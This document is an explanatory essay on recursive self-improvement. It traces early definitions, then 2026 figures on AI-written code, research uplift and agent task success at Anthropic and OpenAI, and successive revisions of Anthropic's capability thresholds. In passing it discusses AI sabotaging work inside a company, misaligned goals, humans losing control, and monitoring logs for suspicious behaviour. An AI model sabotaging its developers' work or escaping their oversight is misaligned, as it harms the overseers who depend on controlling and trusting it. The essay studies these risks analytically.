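### "AI writes its own code"

If the founders asked for so much, the idea that the danger begins when AI writes its own code may have been a popular shorthand. Yudkowsky had some part in it, because he summed up the narrow sense as "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM", the computer's working memory, while the program runs. He was picturing a small, clean program whose source code was the AI's mind. The abilities of today's AI lie instead in a neural network's billions of numbers, which training has adjusted. Most of the code that an AI writes at an AI company is ordinary software for training, running or using such networks.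 Saying that an AI writes its own code could once have meant that a mind was redesigning itself, but it can now mean that an AI is fixing the layout of a chat window.

The evidence for the shorthand is thin, though. Scott Alexander recalled that in 2010 "everyone" saw an AI editing its own code as a sign of the end. By then Yudkowsky had been arguing for more than a year that this wasn't sufficient. A popular article from those years that treated code-writing as the danger point would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

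A search for worried writers who named AI coding as the danger sign before 2023 found very little. The nearest match is Michaël Trazzi's April 2022 forum post *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*, about GitHub's tool for completing lines of code. Trazzi proposed counting takeoff, the rise to superintelligence, from the first AI that meaningfully helps people build AI, rather than from the arrival of human-level AI, as Bostrom had. One of his examples was a coding tool that made machine-learning engineers substantially more productive, so that they accepted something like 100 times as many suggestions as Copilot's users then did. He reasoned that if a tool makes its developers 1% faster, the next version arrives sooner and helps a little more. People would stay involved throughout this phase, which might last months or years, and eventually the AI might take off by itself.

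AI that writes most of a company's code under human direction would easily meet Trazzi's condition. But he described that condition as the start of a process, which he thought might stall because usable training code was running short and errors accumulated in longer programs. A critic who accused him of raising the bar would also need to find a later statement in which he did so.

*Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, from July 2022, says that "Recursive self-improvement is already here". All of its examples needed people to make them work, and the post presents them as the underwhelming start of an exponential. Shortly before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, another forum writer took rapid gains in coding and mathematics as a sign that a critical threshold was near. To reach that threshold, a model would have to be able to code, understand the code that produced it, and have some scientific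 intuition.

In the replies to the July post, readers argued about what such examples prove. One reasoned that believers in a sudden explosion had expected either slow gains or an explosion by now, while believers in gradual progress had expected only slow gains, so slow gains favoured the second group. Another answered that nobody in the first group had ever predicted an explosion from such minor help. The first reply to this said that the evidence might be weak, but that believers in an explosion had made few concrete claims about what would surprise them. That complaint is fair for most of them, but Yudkowsky's 2008 list is an exception.

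On this evidence, the writers who set a low bar in 2022 said that the process was starting, and the founders had set a high bar from the beginning. Some writer may well have started with the low bar and later switched to the high one, but anyone who makes that accusation has to provide the quotation.

### Whether the term has changed its meaning

Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that the real shift has been in the meaning of the term. On his reading, Yudkowsky meant one AI rewriting the procedure by which it thinks. Such an AI might notice that its working memory is too small for research and directly enlarge it. Today's systems have no special insight into how they work. If one automated research, the model it was improving would be a black box to it, and it would mostly select training data, tune settings and improve practice tasks,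 as human researchers do.

Lermen thinks an AI that understands itself can make changes quickly and probably knows how its own goals are stored, so it may be able to preserve them. In his view, an AI that trains a successor works more slowly and has the same difficulty people have in giving the new system the right goals, and each generation may drift further. He still expects automated research to speed up progress substantially, and thinks either route ends by default with humans losing control and the world ending.

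Lermen is right about the term as Yudkowsky defined it on 1 December 2008, but the worry is older and broader. Good wrote about machines designing better machines, and Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 about computers doing research. Lermen also reports that Yudkowsky thought self-improvement in the narrow sense would almost certainly lead to a fast takeoff. This leaves out the compiler and EURISKO, Yudkowsky's examples of self-improvement that fizzled. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* page, which Lermen cites for the narrow sense, defines the term as improving "one's own ability of making self-improvements". That wording would also cover a company and its AI models taken together, if "one" can be a company.

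The same split appears in a forum discussion, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, which separates an "easy" form from a "hard" one. GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch is an example of the easy form. In the hard form, which is perhaps impossible for neural networks, GPT-5 would turn itself into a different kind of system without losing anything it knows. According to the post, the hard form carries no danger of misalignment (an AI ending up with goals its makers didn't intend) because there is no successor to misalign. That seems too hopeful, since an AI that preserves its goals perfectly will also preserve bad ones.

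One reply is that there is a continuum rather than a division. Claude writes most of the code for improving Claude Code, the program people use to code with Claude, and some people call this an early, partial form of recursive self-improvement. The question is then how little humans must be involved before it fully counts. That's a good question, but the example is weaker than it sounds, because Claude Code is a tool built around the model, and rewriting it doesn't change the model. The tool contributes to a better model only by helping the people or AI that train the next one.

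AI companies also use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Anthropic, whose definition requires an AI to build its successor entirely by itself, says that this has not happened yet. OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* also reports that many observers see a large gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole effort. The two companies may be describing the same facts under different definitions.

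A gradual change can still cross a threshold. One reader of the July 2022 post imagined AI's share of the improvements rising from a little to 60%, then 90%, 98% and 99.5%, until people had nothing left to do. No step in that sequence is clearly the one at which to become alarmed. But in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, *k* can also rise smoothly, and the reaction behaves completely differently once *k* passes 1. So people who call AI coding an early form of self-improvement and people who say the explosion needs much more can both be right.

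Yudkowsky's forecast of a jump within weeks or hours was about self-improvement in the narrow sense, a mind editing itself. It would be unfair to test it on a company that spends months training a successor. But he also tied the jump to the ability to do AI theory, so if AI acquires that ability and no jump follows, the forecast will have failed even under the narrow definition.

### A similar dispute about human values

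In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, accused Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger of misremembering what they had once found difficult. He distinguished between an AI *understanding* what people value, someone *specifying* those values, and an AI *caring* about them. Specifying means producing a function that rates any outcome roughly as people would, and caring means acting on the values. Barnett agreed that MIRI never expected AI to lack understanding, and he asked readers at the top of his post not to read him as claiming otherwise. He argued that MIRI had described specifying and caring as two hard problems, and that GPT-4 had made specifying look much easier.

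He has quotations to support this. In one essay, Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie hurling her out of it because the wish left out everything else the person wanted. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the example of the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. GPT-4 generally does what people mean and gives sensible answers when asked which outcomes are good.

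MIRI's reply, as Barnett summarises it, is that the hard part was always getting an AI to care. Some written support for this predates GPT-4. In June 2022 Soares and Bensinger wrote of GPT-3 giving "aligned" answers to simple ethical questions that this was "never where we thought the difficulty" lay. They can't have invented the reply to explain away GPT-4, but GPT-3 had already produced the same kind of evidence. MIRI's 2017 research agenda is better support. It warned that a system clever enough to work out its makers' goals would not necessarily pursue them. But the other side can quote the same agenda, because it also called it implausible, even for simple tasks, to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine could use, and suggested that AI might learn values from data instead.

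Barnett shows that MIRI's writers treated specification as a separate and real difficulty. It is less clear whether GPT-4 has largely removed it, because Barnett found no short definition of the problem in MIRI's writings and had to supply his own. His definition requires a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgment. He argues that Yudkowsky set no higher standard in his essay, since Yudkowsky located the values in an ordinary person's brain. But Barnett also describes the problem as finding a function that an AI can *safely* optimise, which is a harder test. Sensible answers to questions don't show that the same judgments would stay reliable if a very powerful system searched for whatever outcome scored highest.

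The clearest misjudgment Barnett found was about language. In 2010 someone suggested that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Bensinger has since conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good with language before it could match people at science.

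## Checking whether AI has met the original conditions

Nobody publishes a measure of whether an AI can do AI theory, or of how much of the effort to improve an AI comes from the AI itself. AI companies publish proxies instead, such as the share of their code that AI writes. That proxy became well known because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a forecast about it.

### The 90% forecast

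In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. He was forecasting AI-assisted coding and did not set a threshold for alarm.

About seven months later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Benioff asked whether AI now wrote 90% of all the company's code. Amodei said that it did on many teams, but "not uniformly".

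Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, checked the claim that October in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He read the forecast charitably, as a claim about Anthropic rather than about all professional programmers. He counted merged code, meaning code added to a shared codebase that colleagues may use or the company may release. He left out code that models produce during training and most single-use scripts. He included code that nobody would have bothered to write before AI, as long as it was the kind of thing employees sometimes write.

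By this measure, he thought AI wrote about half of Anthropic's code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company as a whole might have been near 90% if the count included all code that was at all useful, even throwaway scripts, but he doubted most people would understand the claim that way. He concluded that the forecast had failed, and guessed that it would take nine to fifteen months to come true. His estimate relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders could not check it.

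Greenblatt also argued that AI writing 90% of code would be less impressive than it sounds. He guessed that it would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. Suppose a programmer still writes 100 lines a day by hand, while an AI adds 900 lines for a web page that displays her results a bit more nicely. AI now writes 90% of her code, but she gets hardly any more done. Staff at an AI company may also use AI more than is strictly useful, to learn how to use it or to test their own product.

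The gain could be this small even if the quality of the code hasn't fallen, because well-written code can have little value. A reviewer may check that a web page works without asking whether anyone needed it. One reader doubted that the gain was so small, arguing that programmers at a good company are responsible for what they merge, so quality would have to have fallen a long way. That reader would have been surprised by a gain of less than a factor of four.

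### What Anthropic reported in 2026

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a first version of its coding tool, Claude Code. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

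Greenblatt's two ways of counting therefore still give different results, though the gap is much smaller than in October 2025. On the stricter count, Amodei's forecast had not clearly come true eight months after its deadline, but AI was writing most of the code on either count.

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. "Typical" may be the wrong word, because the figure is the number of lines merged divided by the number of contributors, and a few very prolific people could raise that average a lot. Anthropic says the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and ignores quality. It also says it doesn't reward anyone for writing more lines, which removes one obvious reason to pad code.

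The third figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, compared with having no AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people may not have thought carefully about the question and tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gives good evidence of that tendency. Experienced open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR (2026) also judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

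These figures are weak evidence of research judgment, so Anthropic tested that separately. It reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Various Claude models saw the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

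The test used only moments when Anthropic's researchers had done badly, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. Anthropic acknowledges this, and it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong. The models won only about 20% of the time on those. If every decision were one of these two kinds, the researchers would have to take a wrong turn in more than two-thirds of their decisions for Claude to beat them overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since all the models faced the same moments.

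Claude does better when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These numbers depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so they don't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster.

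In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap the strong model closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

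### From lines of code to uplift

*Uplift* is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Producing eight times as much code doesn't mean an uplift of eight, because researchers also read, think, plan experiments and talk to colleagues. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, published a note in which he tries to estimate how much uplift it does mean. He presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

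Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics in which output depends on two inputs, here code and everything else. The fraction of a researcher's time that coding took up before AI is β. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* and changes nothing else, the researcher's output is multiplied by *M* to the power β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values that the people he asked found reasonable. With *M* at 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

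The estimated uplift depends heavily on the assumption that coding takes half of the time. The same formula would give an uplift of 1.9 if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3 if it took 70%. Kwa says he is very unsure of the share and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

He does vary how easily code can replace other kinds of work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers with a fast coding tool soon have all the code they can use and spend their time on other work. In one such case they spend only 17% of their time coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for code output to have risen eightfold. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding. In a case where they spend 83% of their time on it, they need to be only 4.8 times faster to produce eight times as much. The uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. These results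 are close partly by luck, because the effects happen to cancel when code output rises by a factor near 7.4.

In the extreme case, research would need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then free only half of a researcher's time, so the researcher could do twice as much other work and would need only twice as much code. Kwa rules this case out because Anthropic's code has risen eightfold, but that follows only if the extra code is useful. If three-quarters of the code were worthless, the figures would still fit the extreme case.

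A more realistic version of the model separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code and assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes coding much more. If each kind took half of the coding time before AI, low-stakes coding would now be about 23 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster. The uplift would then be about 2.5. Across the mixes Kwa considers plausible, the uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

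Kwa gives three main reasons why the true figure may be lower. The first is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment, ten programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, reduces the eightfold rise in code per person to a factor of 4.4 and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and the newer models that raised it to 8 times don't seem much wordier.

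People also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand. At METR, someone made a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and someone redid a project's entire statistical analysis to check a single result. The formulas also assume that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, though some may be coding more because it has become fun.

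Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding tools alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. His colleague Nate Rush is more skeptical. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Putting that into Kwa's first formula gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also objects more generally that no single measure can show what is going on at this stage. But Kwa's model leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code, and even a modest 1.3-fold improvement in that work would raise his figure of 2.83 to 3.22.

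Either estimate is enough to meet Michaël Trazzi's 2022 condition for the start of takeoff.

The *rate of AI progress*, meaning how fast the best models improve, can rise much less than uplift does, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt that gives people's work slightly more weight than computing power. Under that formula, an uplift of 2.83 multiplies the rate of progress by only 1.77, and doubling the rate requires an uplift of about 3.5.

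### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI has concentrated on measuring its agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work in its research organisation. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not it achieves anything, so the figure doesn't mean that agents do three times as much research as people.

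The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which the company defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even among the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half.

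OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI measured the amount of text, and a decision about what to research takes far fewer words than the code to carry it out. The report also states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, which is more useful.

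In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. It estimated that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

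These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The mix of tasks changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what agents are good at. Delegating fewer hopeless tasks would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same.

By October the average researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays a day. The researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgment. They said people came up with the ideas they discussed for one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped come up with key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

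That last remark is the closest either report comes to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 condition that an AI be able to do AI theory as researchers do. It is still weak evidence, because "helped" could mean that the agent had the idea or that it ran the experiment that gave a person the idea.

### How much AI leads, and how fast models improve

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. This estimate comes closer to measuring Bostrom's crossover, the point at which a system's own actions drive most of its improvement. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

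In May, when Claude was already writing more than 80% of the merged code, it must have led a much smaller share of the research, so the share of code was a poor measure of how far AI had taken over. If leading the work is a fair measure of driving it, Anthropic had not reached the crossover by August, although the share Claude led had risen steeply over six months. That share is a rough estimate, because the company gives more weight to tasks that take up more human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

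METR looked at the results of this work rather than the work itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

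According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

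METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it has raised the rate of progress by a factor of about 1.7. Kwa used a completely different method, based on lines of code, and got 1.77. The agreement may be a coincidence, since both estimates have wide margins of error and describe different months, but it is harder to believe now that the extra code is nearly all waste.

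Anthropic's own statements had been slightly more cautious. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the confidential version of that document, the company called it plausible that it had passed that mark, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold.

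All of METR's figures are for well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. An AI could improve quickly at these and still be bad at deciding which problem deserves a year of work.

### Where the conditions stand

Whether AI "runs experiments" depends on how much help one allows. Claude can design and run a series of experiments on a problem it is given, but OpenAI's agents still fail at, or need help with, most of their four-to-eight-hour tasks, so this condition seems partly met. Whether AI chooses research directions is harder to judge. Agents now contribute ideas, and in Anthropic's test they often picked a better next step when a researcher had gone wrong. But choosing what to investigate is a much bigger decision than picking the next step, and both companies say that people make it.

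No AI has built its successor unaided. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described self-improvement without human oversight in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as something the industry must still avoid.

| Condition | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence |
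|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | Met | More than 80% of merged code at Anthropic in May |
| AI runs experiments | Partly met | Whole projects on problems that people chose; 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI completed unaided |
| AI chooses research directions | Unmet | People set the priorities, though agents contribute ideas |
| AI builds a successor unaided | Unmet | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, under supervision |

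## Comparing the old thresholds with the new ones

A *capability threshold* is a condition in an AI company's safety policy that triggers stronger safeguards or further duties when an AI system meets it. Companies date each version of these policies and usually list what they changed, so readers can compare old thresholds with new ones without relying on memory.

Anthropic had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy by July 2026, and five of them changed the test for AI that does AI research. The duties attached to a threshold can also change, so a company might keep the same threshold but require less of itself when its AI reaches it.

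### From software tasks to an entry-level researcher

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards, at a level called ASL-3, if a model succeeded at more than half of a set of autonomy tasks. These tasks take an expert two to eight hours and had to be possible steps towards an AI that copies itself and keeps itself running. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically trigger safeguards. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and it had come to believe that these abilities didn't require ASL-3.

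At the same time, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from that month, reproduces the threshold in full. To meet it, AI had to either "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or cause a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress in one year.

The definition uses *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training contributed another 3-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over two years (35 × 35). The threshold was an observed or projected increase of that size within one year.

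The post raises several problems with this. Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so a company must infer it from noisy benchmark scores. By the time the company has seen a 1,000-fold increase over the past year, progress will be even faster. The test is also harder to meet than the word "doubling" suggests if computing power keeps growing at its old pace. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for about 40% of a normal year's growth. For the total to reach 200%, all other progress must rise from 60% to 160%, or about 2.7 times its normal pace.

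These changes raised the bar. In the discussion under the post, someone disputed parts of a SaferAI critic's claim that the new policy was weaker than the old one, but agreed that the threshold for AI research was "much higher". Still, Anthropic gave a reason for the change and published the new condition before any model was near it, as a company should when it corrects a policy.

If a model met the 2024 threshold, Anthropic had to apply its ASL-3 security standard, which protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from criminals and other non-state attackers. In March 2025 the company split the threshold into two levels and added requirements, but it hardly changed the conditions for reaching it. Automating an entry-level researcher now also required a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model that pursues goals of its own. Dramatic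 acceleration required at least ASL-4 security, which protects against theft by states.

Two months later Anthropic slightly relaxed one of these requirements, so that its ASL-3 standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at the entry-level threshold came from AI sabotaging work inside the company and had little to do with stolen weights.

### What happened to the entry-level test

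Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the entry-level test in February 2026. Its threshold concerns AI that could entirely take over the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers" or speed that work up enormously. The bar for replacing people therefore rose from one junior employee in the 2024 text to large research teams, but the old alternative of fitting two years of progress into one remained.

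Anthropic also added a separate threshold for sabotage. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly use this position to make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes this threshold in a footnote as "similar in spirit" to the old entry-level one and estimates that several past models would meet it. Since March 2025, Anthropic had tied the entry-level threshold to a written case about misaligned AI, and the new threshold lowers the bar for that concern.

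The sabotage threshold is about access and deception. An AI could meet it without being good at research, so meeting it wouldn't show that AI is taking over research work. The policy no longer has a threshold for that stage. Anthropic seems to have noticed the gap, because it wrote in version 3.0 that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding duties.

The duties changed even more than the conditions. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to have the required safeguards in place or restrict its models. Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security strong enough to resist most states is now one of those recommendations. Anthropic's own plans for automated research include pursuing ambitious security projects, keeping central logs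 of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and having at least one outside expert review its reports.

Anthropic's reason was that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has or will soon have a model over the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The old policy was conditional too, since from 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Even so, reaching the threshold for dramatic acceleration commits the company to less now than it did in 2025.

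### Two readings of one sentence

In version 3.0, Anthropic defined the remaining test as the point at which a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers told the company that this was ambiguous. It could mean that AI doubles researchers' productivity, so that they do two years' work in one, or that AI doubles the rate of AI progress, so that the best models improve twice as fast.

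The ambiguity matters because AI may already have doubled productivity without doubling the rate of AI progress. Anthropic's research staff put their productivity uplift at about four, and Thomas Kwa's central estimate was 2.5. Both figures are above a doubling, but Nate Rush's figure of 1.6 is not. By the formula Kwa used, an uplift of 2.5 multiplies the rate of AI progress by only about 1.65. A company with that uplift would have crossed the threshold if it refers to productivity, but would still be well short if it refers to the rate of progress.

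By the same formula, the fourfold uplift that staff estimated would speed up progress about 2.1 times. That would satisfy both readings, but Anthropic thought the true uplift was lower.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified on 2 April that the threshold refers to the rate of progress. A footnote gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve 3-fold, for a total of 9-fold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a total of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If computing power still grew only 3-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling only the pace of algorithmic progress would improve algorithms 9-fold and bring the total to 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal rate.

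Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card five days later. That timing is consistent with the company either answering its readers or thinking of the new model, so it is no evidence of motive. The company's claim about the change, however, can be checked. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) stated that the update didn't "significantly change the substance of the policy". The changelog is slightly less firm, describing the changes as "mostly clarificatory" but also listing "some substantive changes" that make the threshold better reflect its underlying intent.

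The 2024 wording supports Anthropic's reading of the ambiguous sentence. A 1,000-fold increase in effective compute measures how fast models improve, not how much individual researchers get done, so nobody could have read the 2024 threshold as a doubling of productivity. The company introduced the ambiguity when it shortened the definition in version 3.0, and removed it in version 3.1.

Other parts of version 3.1 differ from the 2024 text. AI can now meet the threshold if it is able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In 2024, being able to replace one junior researcher was enough. Version 3.0 had already introduced most of that increase, so Anthropic's statement about the April update can be true even though the bar is far higher than in 2024.

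The test of acceleration also became narrower. In 2024, a 1,000-fold increase in one year would have met it whatever the cause, including a huge rise in spending on chips. Since April 2026, it must also be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. This raises the bar for a good reason, since more spending on chips can speed up progress without any feedback loop.

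Anthropic also changed the baseline it compares progress with. In 2024 the baseline was the average pace from 2018 to 2024. In version 3.1 it was the pace the company would expect if AI weren't contributing much to research. This could make the threshold easier or harder to reach. If progress without AI would have slowed down, for example, the baseline is lower and doubling it is easier.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, revised the threshold again to address a case in which progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace and AI restores it. This would probably have met the threshold in version 3.1, because progress is twice what it would have been without AI, but it doesn't meet the one in version 3.4. Progress must now be both twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI and twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least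 three generations of models before AI contributed much. It must also seem "likely" that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could".

Each of these changes can only make the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and AI that offsets a slowdown may only keep progress steady. That fits the purpose Anthropic had stated earlier. But a company whose AI does half the work of sustaining progress depends heavily on that AI, and no other threshold in the policy measures this dependence. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

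| Version | Test for AI research | Change in the bar | Duty once AI meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automate an entry-level researcher, or fit two years of progress into one | Rose from the 2023 test of two-to-eight-hour tasks | ASL-3 security |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same, as two separate levels | Unchanged | Entry level: ASL-3 security and a written case about misalignment. Acceleration: at least ASL-4 security |
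| 3.0, February 2026 | Automate or dramatically accelerate large, top-tier teams | Rose for replacing people, unchanged for acceleration | The company's own plans, with outside review; delay only in some cases |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replace all research staff, or double the rate of progress because of AI | Clarified on productivity; rose slightly on cause | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but also twice the fastest earlier pace | Rose | As in 3.0 |

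### How Anthropic ruled on its own models

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the entry-level test disappeared, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meet it. The company admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it released the previous model. Meeting the threshold would have required a similar document, so the ruling made less difference than it otherwise would have.

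For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic had to show that the model couldn't replace its research staff or double the rate of progress. It had previously relied on automated research tasks. If a model failed them, it presumably couldn't speed up research much. Mythos Preview passed all the thresholds equivalent to eight hours of skilled human work and two-thirds of those equivalent to 40 hours. In one task, it made code run 399 times as fast, and the 40-hour threshold was 300 times. Anthropic concluded that the tasks could no longer show that a model fell short.

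Anthropic relied mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The officer talked with staff, watched their work, and decided that the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones.

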